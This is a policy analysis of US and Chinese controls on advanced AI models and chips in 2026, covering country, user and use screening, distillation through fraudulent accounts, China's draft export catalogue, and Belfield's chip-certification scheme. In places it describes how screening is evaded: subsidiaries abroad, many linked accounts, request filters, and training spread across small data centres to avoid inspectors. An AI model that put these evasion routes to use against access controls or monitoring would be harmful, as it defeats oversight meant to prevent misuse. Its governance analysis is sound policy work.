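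On 31 May BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy an advanced chip, but it could use a model that ran on thousands of them.

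Each host sets its own policy on such customers. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms. Anthropic also limits access in China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly acted against distillation through subsidiaries in Singapore. A customer that one company turns away can try another. The nuclear suppliers addressed this problem by telling one another about refusals.

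Distillation is harder to detect than a subsidiary. In June 2026 Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so the host has to recognize that thousands of accounts are connected. The same month, OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

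These accusations come from companies that compete with the accused, and the main evidence is in the accusers' private logs. The case of Moonshot AI is even less clear. In July, after speculation that it had used American companies' intellectual property to train its Kimi K3 model, Bessent announced an investigation and possible sanctions. Chinese laboratories have strong engineers, so a good model does not prove copying. If distillation explains much of their progress, access control could slow Chinese developers in a way that chip controls have not; otherwise, it would mainly inconvenience customers.

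### Screening by country, by user and by use

When Anthropic launched its two models in June, it screened users of Mythos 5 and then allowed them almost any request, while it opened Fable 5 to nearly anyone and screened each request. The Commerce Department's order replaced both methods with a nationality test. The three methods require different information and fail in different ways.

| Screening by | What the host has to know | Who may get through | Who may lose out |
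|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Where the user is | Anyone with a false location or an office elsewhere | Harmless users in the listed country |
| Nationality | Citizenship and residence status | A citizen working for a foreign power | Foreign staff, students and customers |
| Ownership | Who ultimately controls the customer | Firms with hidden owners | Harmless subsidiaries of listed companies |
| User | Identity, employer and record | A dishonest insider, or someone with a stolen account | Small or new organisations that nobody has vetted |
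| Use | What the user asks, and patterns over time | Someone who disguises a task or spreads it over many accounts | Researchers whose honest work resembles an attack |

Screening by country takes few resources and can reflect foreign policy, but its targets can avoid it by moving. The Atlantic Council draws this lesson from the spyware company QuaDream, which set up a subsidiary outside Israel when Israeli export controls limited what it could sell in Europe. The think tank recommends tracing ownership through the whole chain of resellers and customers, and following individuals who move from a restricted company to a new one. The suspended BIS rule would do part of this by covering companies at least half owned by listed ones.

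Screening by use fits the danger of cyberattacks better than any test of origin, since an American criminal can do as much damage as a foreign one, but it is far less exact. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still has not reached anything dangerous. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is a milder penalty than a refused licence, and the user can see at once that it has happened.

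Filters on single requests do little against distillation, because each request may be harmless on its own. To detect it, the host needs to know who is behind the accounts, so it again has to check ownership and identity. A sensible access controller would probably use all of these checks and require more proof for more dangerous models, much as Anthropic did when it put Mythos 5 behind vetting and Fable 5 behind filters.

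A licensing office could take over the checks on ownership and identity, since it does similar work for chips. It could not screen how people use the models without seeing what they type. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and admits that this change has lost it goodwill with customers. A public body that did this job itself would hold a month of requests from hundreds of millions of people, many of them citizens of other countries.

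## China's 2026 draft controls on AI exports and the talks with Washington

On 16 October 2026, less than four months after Washington dropped its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, China proposed export controls on its own AI models. The draft, Announcement No. 48, would require licences to send the weights of leading models abroad but, unlike the American order, would let foreigners use most of those models over the internet. Three weeks earlier, the two governments had agreed to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, but neither has accepted inspection by the other.

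### What is draft and what is in force

China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology have proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Exporters may not send a prohibited technology abroad and need a licence for a restricted one. The draft would prohibit six of the AI items and restrict 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The public comment period closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal.

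The announcement also requires exporters to register before sending any technology on the draft list abroad, and to register exports that were already under way. This requirement took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it applies to selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing its use abroad, passing control of it to a foreign entity, and anything else the ministry later specifies. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a requirement, and ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

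The change-of-control trigger would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI-agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta signed that deal in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had to use an investment review to reverse it.

Registration does not seem to have delayed exports so far. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

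### Which models would need a licence

The main item on models covers their "core technology", which includes the weights, key training checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. The developer would need a licence if the model passes any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk compared the first two with estimates from Epoch AI.

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
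|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) | Four, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 |
| World-leading ability | A place in the global top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

The compute threshold is the same as in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The size test matters more in China, because many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb is:

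training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens (word fragments) of training text

By this rule, the model would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, five times as many as China's largest known training runs would allow. It meets the size threshold however little it is trained. But a developer could avoid that threshold by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed chips to stay below American limits.

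The ranking test is the vaguest. It counts public rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or number of calls, without naming a ranking body. A cheap and popular model could therefore need a licence even if it were not especially capable. Unlike a fixed number, the test has the advantage of adjusting as the frontier advances. But a developer who signs a contract in March cannot know whether the model will be in the top ten when it ships in June.

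The draft would also control exports of some models because of their training data. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data", whose leak could gravely threaten political security, the economy or social order, and restrict exports of those trained on less sensitive "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that this could apply even if the data never left China. The restriction would not apply if the important data were lawfully public. Nor would it apply if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer met other conditions, such as ensuring that the model's answers did not reproduce the important data.

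### Agents, clusters and hacking tools

The draft sets separate rules for models and for agents, which use other software to carry out tasks. Exporters would need a licence for agent technology that plans tasks, coordinates several agents, uses tools or makes strategic decisions, if it meets set levels of accuracy, success or task depth. The draft would ban exports of high-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure.

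The draft would require a licence to export some technologies for AI computing clusters and chip design, but not to export products made with them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists technology for connecting more than 10,000 AI processors, sharing work among them and keeping the cluster running when some fail. The draft also covers some methods of designing AI and memory chips.

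The draft controls closest to American worries about Mythos 5 concern hacking. China would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code, alters it to escape detection and could attack sensitive state systems. It would require licenses to export AI that finds vulnerabilities. It would also require them for high-performing translation systems for China's minority languages, which have little to do with dangerous AI.

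### Four ways to supply the same model

Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur wants an unpublished Chinese model with more than two trillion parameters. The Commerce Ministry's answers about the draft, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), suggest the following results if the draft becomes law unchanged.

| How the company gets the model | What the developer would need |
|---|---|
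| It uses the model over the internet | Nothing |
| The developer runs the model in its own cloud in Malaysia | An automatic licence |
| The developer installs the model on the company's servers | An ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights and the company downloads them | An automatic licence to publish |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a hosted model is not an export, because the model does not move. American cloud companies thought BIS had taken the same position before June 2026. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, even though the customer gets a copy of some weights. The exemption for hosted use mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether foreigners could use a prohibited one online.

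Much depends on how quickly automatic licences are issued. The ministry says exports under them could basically leave as soon as the exporter reports them. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that no procedure for automatic licences exists yet for technology, and that for goods they usually take ten working days. Colville expects the ministries to watch open-source releases rather than obstruct them. But the controls would let them delay a release, and in 2025 the Commerce Ministry badly disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing licences slowly.

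The controls would not cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the catalogue changes. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have counted as restricted technology because it supports a DeepSeek model that topped a popular usage ranking.

### The Chinese draft beside the American rules

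| | China's draft | US rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licence for some design methods; finished chips free | Licence for advanced chips, depending on the destination and the buyer's home country |
| Closed weights | Licence above any of the three thresholds | No entry on the control list; BIS can require a licence by letter |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence | Free |
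| Hosted access | Free for restricted models | Normally free, but Commerce restricted two models by letter in June |
| Data centres abroad | Automatic licence for technology sent to centres that Chinese companies build and run | Licence for the chips if the centre serves Chinese companies on a large scale |
| Agents | Licence or ban, depending on performance and use | No separate entry |
| Stated purpose | Keeping AI under human control and preventing misuse | Limiting China's military modernisation, and in June an unspecified security concern |
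| Who may appeal a decision | The exporter, to the ministry or a Chinese court | Anyone directly harmed by it, to the head of BIS |

The stated purposes do not explain every item on either list. ChinaTalk finds that several Chinese items mainly protect intellectual property, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called such protection a matter of national security. A top-ten ranking identifies valuable models at least as well as it identifies dangerous ones. The American chip controls also apply to far more than the Chinese army.

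The rights of appeal come from general trade law in both countries. Under the US export regulations, a company has 45 days to appeal a decision such as a refused licence, but it cannot use this procedure to challenge a rule. The buyer in Kuala Lumpur therefore could not appeal the rule that put Malaysia on the list of countries needing licences. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review, so a company that sues usually has to argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers, as Legion did. China's regulations on technology trade let a company sue or ask for reconsideration, but the ministry that made the decision handles the reconsideration. Neither system offers a forum that the other government would regard as neutral.

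### What a shared list would require

The two lists barely overlap, so the governments would first need an item to put on both. Washington could restore its entry for model weights, or describe dangerous capabilities in technical terms, as Mayer Brown suggested after the June order. Hacking tools seem the best candidate, because the Chinese ministry also fears that non-state groups could get them. The governments would then need tests that produce the same result in both countries. A compute threshold could do this if developers reported honestly, but a top-ten ranking could not until the governments agreed on whose ranking to use.

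Mutual recognition would be harder. One country would accept another's licensing in place of its own, as the United States does with Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking machines. China is the main target of the American chip controls, and Washington will not let Beijing decide which Chinese companies may buy the chips. The two governments also have conflicting aims for data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Beijing might quickly approve sending a model to a Chinese company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur, while BIS refused to license the chips to run it.

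China and the United States could still agree to restrict a few items that neither wants third parties to have. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Nuclear Suppliers Group during an arms race. Such a Chinese–American group would fall short of a single control body. To stop a refused buyer from trying the other country, each government would have to tell its rival whom it had turned down and for what, and both would find that uncomfortable.

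### An incident channel without inspectors

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). President Trump and Xi agreed to the system in Washington later that week. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, promised another exchange by November, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. On the term "super intelligence", it said only that it respected the American choice.

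Two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. His example of an incident that would trigger an alert is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

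These are sensible things to warn a rival about, since an accident could look like an attack. But an alert contains only what the sender chooses to reveal, and a government that learns of a dangerous model before anything goes wrong might have no duty to disclose it. As a way of joining controls, the channel only lets separate bodies share a narrow range of information.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China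 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set "minimum guardrails", but does not describe them.

Neither side announced any means of verification, and the promise about military decisions would be especially hard to verify. An inspector who watched an officer approve a target could not easily tell whether the officer had made the decision or merely accepted the software's recommendation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

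### A Chinese-led organisation and the charge of containment

China also proposed a wider body in July 2025, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to help countries share AI technology and agree on rules. Its likely seat is Shanghai. In its answers on Announcement No. 48, as reported by IT之家, the Commerce Ministry promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports that the organization's members need to build up their abilities, share technology and make rules together. Membership could therefore make it easier to get Chinese AI.

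This resembles the chemical treaty's trade rules, which gave countries a reason to join. But members of that treaty also accept inspectors, whereas the ministry mentions no safety standard or inspection in return for easier exports. This suggests the organisation would do more to spread AI than to control it. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

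Beijing suspects that the United States raises AI security partly to hold China back. On 8 September US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation. The next day China's Commerce Ministry replied that everyone in the industry distils, including American companies that learn from Chinese open models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化*. It accused Washington of using state power to protect a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

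American officials answer that the copying could strengthen China's armed forces and its cyberattacks, as well as save Chinese companies money. Bessent has warned that if China took the lead in AI, nothing else would matter, because even the large US defence budget could not make up for it. The military concern is reasonable, but Bessent's warning also supports part of the Chinese complaint, because he treats staying ahead as a security goal in itself. China would have little reason to agree to a rule written for that purpose, however safe it made the technology.

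The remote-access rule took effect at a bad time for the talks, on 19 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 17 November that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and had broken understandings between the two countries. The Commerce Department said it was only bringing remote use into line with its existing controls on shipments.

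## A proposal to sell chips only to states with certified AI rules

The United States already decides which countries may buy the best AI chips, based on alliances, trade bargaining and where a buyer has its headquarters. In 2024, Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed instead that a country could buy large numbers of advanced chips only if it had rules for training powerful models and let inspectors check that it enforced them. Nuclear suppliers similarly sell reactors only to states under safeguards.

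The proposal has four parts, which governments could build one at a time. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

| Institution | What it would do | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules | Make companies report, assess and secure their largest training runs | Licensing of nuclear plants |
| International AI Agency | Set standards, check that states and companies meet them, and spread the benefits of AI | IAEA |
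| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny large quantities of advanced chips to states that the agency has not found compliant | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Allied public-private project | Carry out the largest training runs | The F-35 fighter programme |

The first three parts link separate bodies without merging them. A company would answer to its national regulator, the agency would inspect, and each exporting state would still issue its own licences. The allied project comes much closer to a single control body, because it could end up holding the best chips and the weights of the best models, and deciding who uses them.

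### Which training runs the rules would cover

The domestic rules would apply to training runs that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that governments would raise over time. Regulating dangerous abilities directly would be more precise, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then a thief could already have copied the weights.

A company would first have to notify its government of a planned training run. Later it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it might have to wait for approval. It would have to protect the model's weights to a set standard. Belfield uses the research organisation RAND's five security levels, and reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, which would probably be enough to stop a criminal gang. The owners of large data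 centres would report how customers used them, and independent testers would examine a finished model before its release.

Inspectors also need to know who is capable of breaking these rules. An H100 chip spends much of a large run waiting for data, so about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, some 40 percent of its top speed, is realistic. Then:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

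A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

| Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 8,000 | 1 year |
| 29,000 | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

By this measure, the company in Kuala Lumpur with its 1,000 chips is not a threat, but an owner of 29,000 chips is. That many chips would be hard to hide, because at 700 watts each they draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. If chips were twice as fast, half as many would be needed, so the agency would have to count computing power rather than chips.

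### One state's route to certification

Suppose the agency exists, the chip-exporting states have signed the agreement, and Malaysia wants a data centre with 30,000 advanced chips. Under this design, events might go as follows:

1. Malaysia passes a law with the duties described above, sets up a regulator and applies to the agency.
2. The agency starts with documents, comparing what Malaysian developers have published with the law and with independent test results. It then monitors large data centres remotely, and later sends inspectors to examine racks chosen at random.
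3. The agency finds Malaysia compliant, and exporting states may now license large sales.
4. The data centre buys its chips. Each chip has an identity number, and every seller, reseller and owner records the transfer in a shared registry.
5. Two years later auditors find that 2,000 chips are missing and that the regulator ignored warnings. The agency withdraws its finding and exporters stop selling. If Malaysia repairs its system, they can reconsider.

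How well the scheme works depends largely on who votes in the third and fifth steps. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the IAEA's Board waited until September 2026 to report it to the Security Council. The chip exporters would not have to wait for the Council. Belfield counts only five places whose participation is essential: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But Malaysia's certificate would then be useful only if Washington were willing to honour it. If American officials still thought Malaysia a smuggling route, they would turn it away despite its certificate, as the Australia Group does with some members of the chemical treaty.

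The penalty also works slowly, because Malaysia would keep its other 28,000 chips, enough for three or four runs at the threshold every year. Belfield argues that states cannot stockpile advanced chips because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. "Months" seems too short, since the H200 went on sale in 2024 and was still valuable enough in December 2025 for the US government to demand a quarter of the proceeds from sales to China.

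### Finding missing chips

Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start a registry. It would cover only the most advanced AI chips, about one in every 400,000 chips. The next step is a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. If a distributor in Penang records receiving a chip and nobody records receiving it afterwards, the distributor has to explain the loss, so it has a reason to check its customers.

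Auditors would not have to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, the chance of noticing after *n* random checks is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 2,000 of 30,000 chips were missing, checking 50 at random would give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If someone diverted 29,000 chips from a world stock of 10 million, just over 1,000 checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. So Belfield is probably right that random audits would catch diversion on the scale of a frontier training run, as long as smugglers can't replace the chips with fakes that carry copied identity numbers.

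A chip in the right place may still be used to train a forbidden model. In one test Belfield describes, an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. But chips in a commercial data centre are busy with ordinary customers' work most of the time, so a late answer there proves little. Inspectors would need to tell training from everyday use. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists this distinction among the things that can be verified now or in the near future, along with the amount of compute and its location.

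Exporters could also require features in the chip itself. Besides the location checks in the Chip Security Act, Belfield discusses three:

- Networking limits slow the links between chips, so that nobody can join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Exporters might sell such chips to states that cannot buy normal ones.
- Multiparty control prevents a large run from starting until several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys.
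- Remote enforcement makes the chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a valid digital certificate.

Remote enforcement would close the gap in the Malaysian case because it would shut off even the chips already delivered. But it would also be the hardest option to get buyers to accept, because a government that worries about Washington turning off a hosted model is unlikely to want chips that can be turned off remotely.

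Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley, who co-wrote an October 2026 working paper. They want chipmakers to produce only "inference-only" chips for perhaps ten years. These chips would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. The paper proposes a general pause, but the same chips could make the Secure Chips Agreement less harsh, since a country without a certificate could still buy enough hardware to run AI services.

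### A joint project for the largest runs

The fourth institution is a response to the rising cost of training. In 2024 Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, and expected the cost to grow a thousandfold within a decade if the trend continued. A run in 2030 might use 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which at the rate above would take 29 million chips for 100 days. Few companies could pay for that, so the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would build the cluster together.

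People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield rejects that comparison because CERN's work has little military use. He compares the project instead to the F-35 fighter, which allies helped pay for in return for different degrees of access. The cluster would be in the United States, under American security. The United States would make decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. The partners would have some leverage, since the project would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

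The partners would begin with a pilot run. If it went well, the remaining private and national projects could join, and chipmakers could sell their best chips first, or exclusively, to the joint project. Users in member countries would get hosted access. Alternatively, licensed bodies in each country would hold copies of the weights, and the International AI Agency would check that nobody passed them on.

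Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and a national one on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and feasibility deserves more than equal weight because companies have kept building their own clusters. According to Nautilus, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at the Stargate site in Texas, and a company that can still do this has little reason to hand the work over to an allied project.

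In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a more exclusive arrangement, a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The consortium would be exempt from a worldwide compute cap that applied to everyone else. A commenter on a proposed *international treaty for global compute caps* calls such an exemption a very bad idea. If the reason for the cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it makes no difference who builds it. This objection is weaker against Belfield's project, which is meant to assess and test its models throughout. But once the project had absorbed its rivals, the American regulator would be judging a project that its own government led.

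### Certifying countries instead of projects

Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres, whereas *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether each state's regulator was doing its job and normally leave the companies to that regulator. A state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. The organisation's models include the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering.

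Such a plan is easier for the leading AI countries to accept because no foreign inspectors would enter their laboratories and leak what they saw. But it relies on regulators to be tough on their own companies. This is risky, as in the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, when the Japanese and Norwegian governments each believed a false description from a domestic company.

Trager and colleagues suggest that members could both deny chips to uncertified countries and ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. The import ban would affect even countries that already had chips or could make their own. If Malaysia lost its certificate, its data centre could keep running but would lose many of its foreign customers. The ban would be hard to apply to physical goods, though, because a customs officer cannot see whether an engineer designed a pump with a model from an uncertified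 country.

Certification could also depend on enforcing these bans, so a country that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Normally each state is tempted to let others bear the cost of sanctions. Trager and colleagues point out that under this rule, states could avoid enforcing sanctions only by acting together. The plan excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which makes it easier to agree on but gives governments an obvious place to hide projects.

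Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. More than three years later, the organisation does not exist. In December 2026, Trager wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that there was little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. The article recommends an international standards body for AI, modelled on the boards that govern global finance.

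*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) starts with a smaller group, the United States and its democratic allies. Its title refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to spread the benefits of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers, and led to the IAEA. The proposal would work by regulating the AI supply chain, which Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024) discuss in *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*. Belfield also relies on the allies' control over chips, but describes in more detail what a country would have to do to get them.

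Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a nonproliferation regime, a verification regime, and an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. Belfield's plan contains a version of each. Governments could start with domestic rules and postpone choosing among them, but they could also never adopt the parts of the plan that bind other countries.

### China

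Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of China's general rivalry with the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. But unlike the 2024 controls, the Secure Chips Agreement would offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips by accepting inspection.

Since January 2026, however, the United States has considered sales of H200 chips to China case by case, without asking for domestic rules on frontier training. China has little reason to accept inspectors in return for chips it can get through trade talks. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that there are probably majorities in both parties for restoring the chip controls and acting against smuggling, and thinks this would give Washington more leverage in negotiating a treaty. Salib (2026) warns in *How to Make an AI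 Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. Salib would threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each of the two states. They follow this with a proposed framework in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing. Suppose each scores the outcomes like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

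| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) is more than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one half. Inspectors could raise each side's estimate of *p* above that level by giving it reason to believe that the other is holding back. But if a government values racing ahead of a restrained rival at 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. Inspection alone cannot change that, but a penalty such as losing access to chips might, if it were large enough to bring the 5 below 4. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China took the lead suggests that some American officials' preferences are closer to those of the government that values racing ahead at 5.

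### The plan's assumptions in 2026

Belfield says the plan would be much less convincing if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved enough to replace compute, or if developers could easily spread training over many sites. The plan also depends on chip production staying concentrated.

More compute still helps, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds that each step in capability requires multiplying the amount used. But a developer close behind the leader can advance with less. The article puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the Americans through distillation, published ideas and other means. A Mozilla estimate quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* puts open-weight models just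 over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

This is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. No Chinese model released by October 2026 had been trained with anywhere near 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so Belfield's rules would have missed them all, even though the best were only about half a year behind the frontier. Raising the threshold over time would make the problem worse. If the aim is to control dangerous abilities wherever they appear, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

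The proposal's assumption that chip supply is concentrated has held up better than its others. Most of the important steps in making chips still depend on a few companies, and Huawei's output is only a small fraction of Nvidia's.

The evidence on distributed training is thin. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. If a frontier run took twice as long, someone could still finish it in 100 days with 58,000 chips spread across 58 data centres of 1,000 each, and each centre would look as harmless as the company in Kuala Lumpur. A registry would help if it showed that the centres had a common owner. OpenAI's use of the Stargate site shows that a leading developer still prefers large sites, but someone trying to avoid inspectors might accept the delay.

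A 2026 paper from the Hoover Institution argues that the problem of verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier dual-use technologies. Belfield replies to such objections that a model may be intangible, but training it requires chips, buildings and power. This is a good answer for training, but it is weak once the model exists, because a copy can run on far fewer chips than it took to train the original. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes workable ways to check some agreements, but says that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

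### What exists so far

Governments have made most progress on domestic rules. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Hoover Institution paper notes that frontier AI laws in California and New York took effect in 2026. The US government's review of models before release is voluntary. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before training and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Both measures closely resemble Belfield's domestic rules. A bill to enact them would need 60 votes in the Senate and, if the president vetoed it, two thirds of both houses. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with a path to mutual recognition with allies, which could be a modest start on certification.

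The nearest thing to an International AI Agency is the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. The members include Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, but not China. Belfield hoped that their joint tests would lead to common standards and then to monitoring. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes letting the network pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The British and American institutes now test models largely with the developers' consent. Both have dropped "safety" from their names. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets this as a shift from reducing a shared risk to seeking an advantage.

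There is no international chip registry, and no exporter requires buyers to have certified AI rules. The United States does attach conditions to some sales. CNAS (2025) advised it to build secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that would keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. Such conditions protect the seller's position, whereas certification would let any country that met the standard buy chips. Access to American technology does attract partners, even ones with little else in common. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January.

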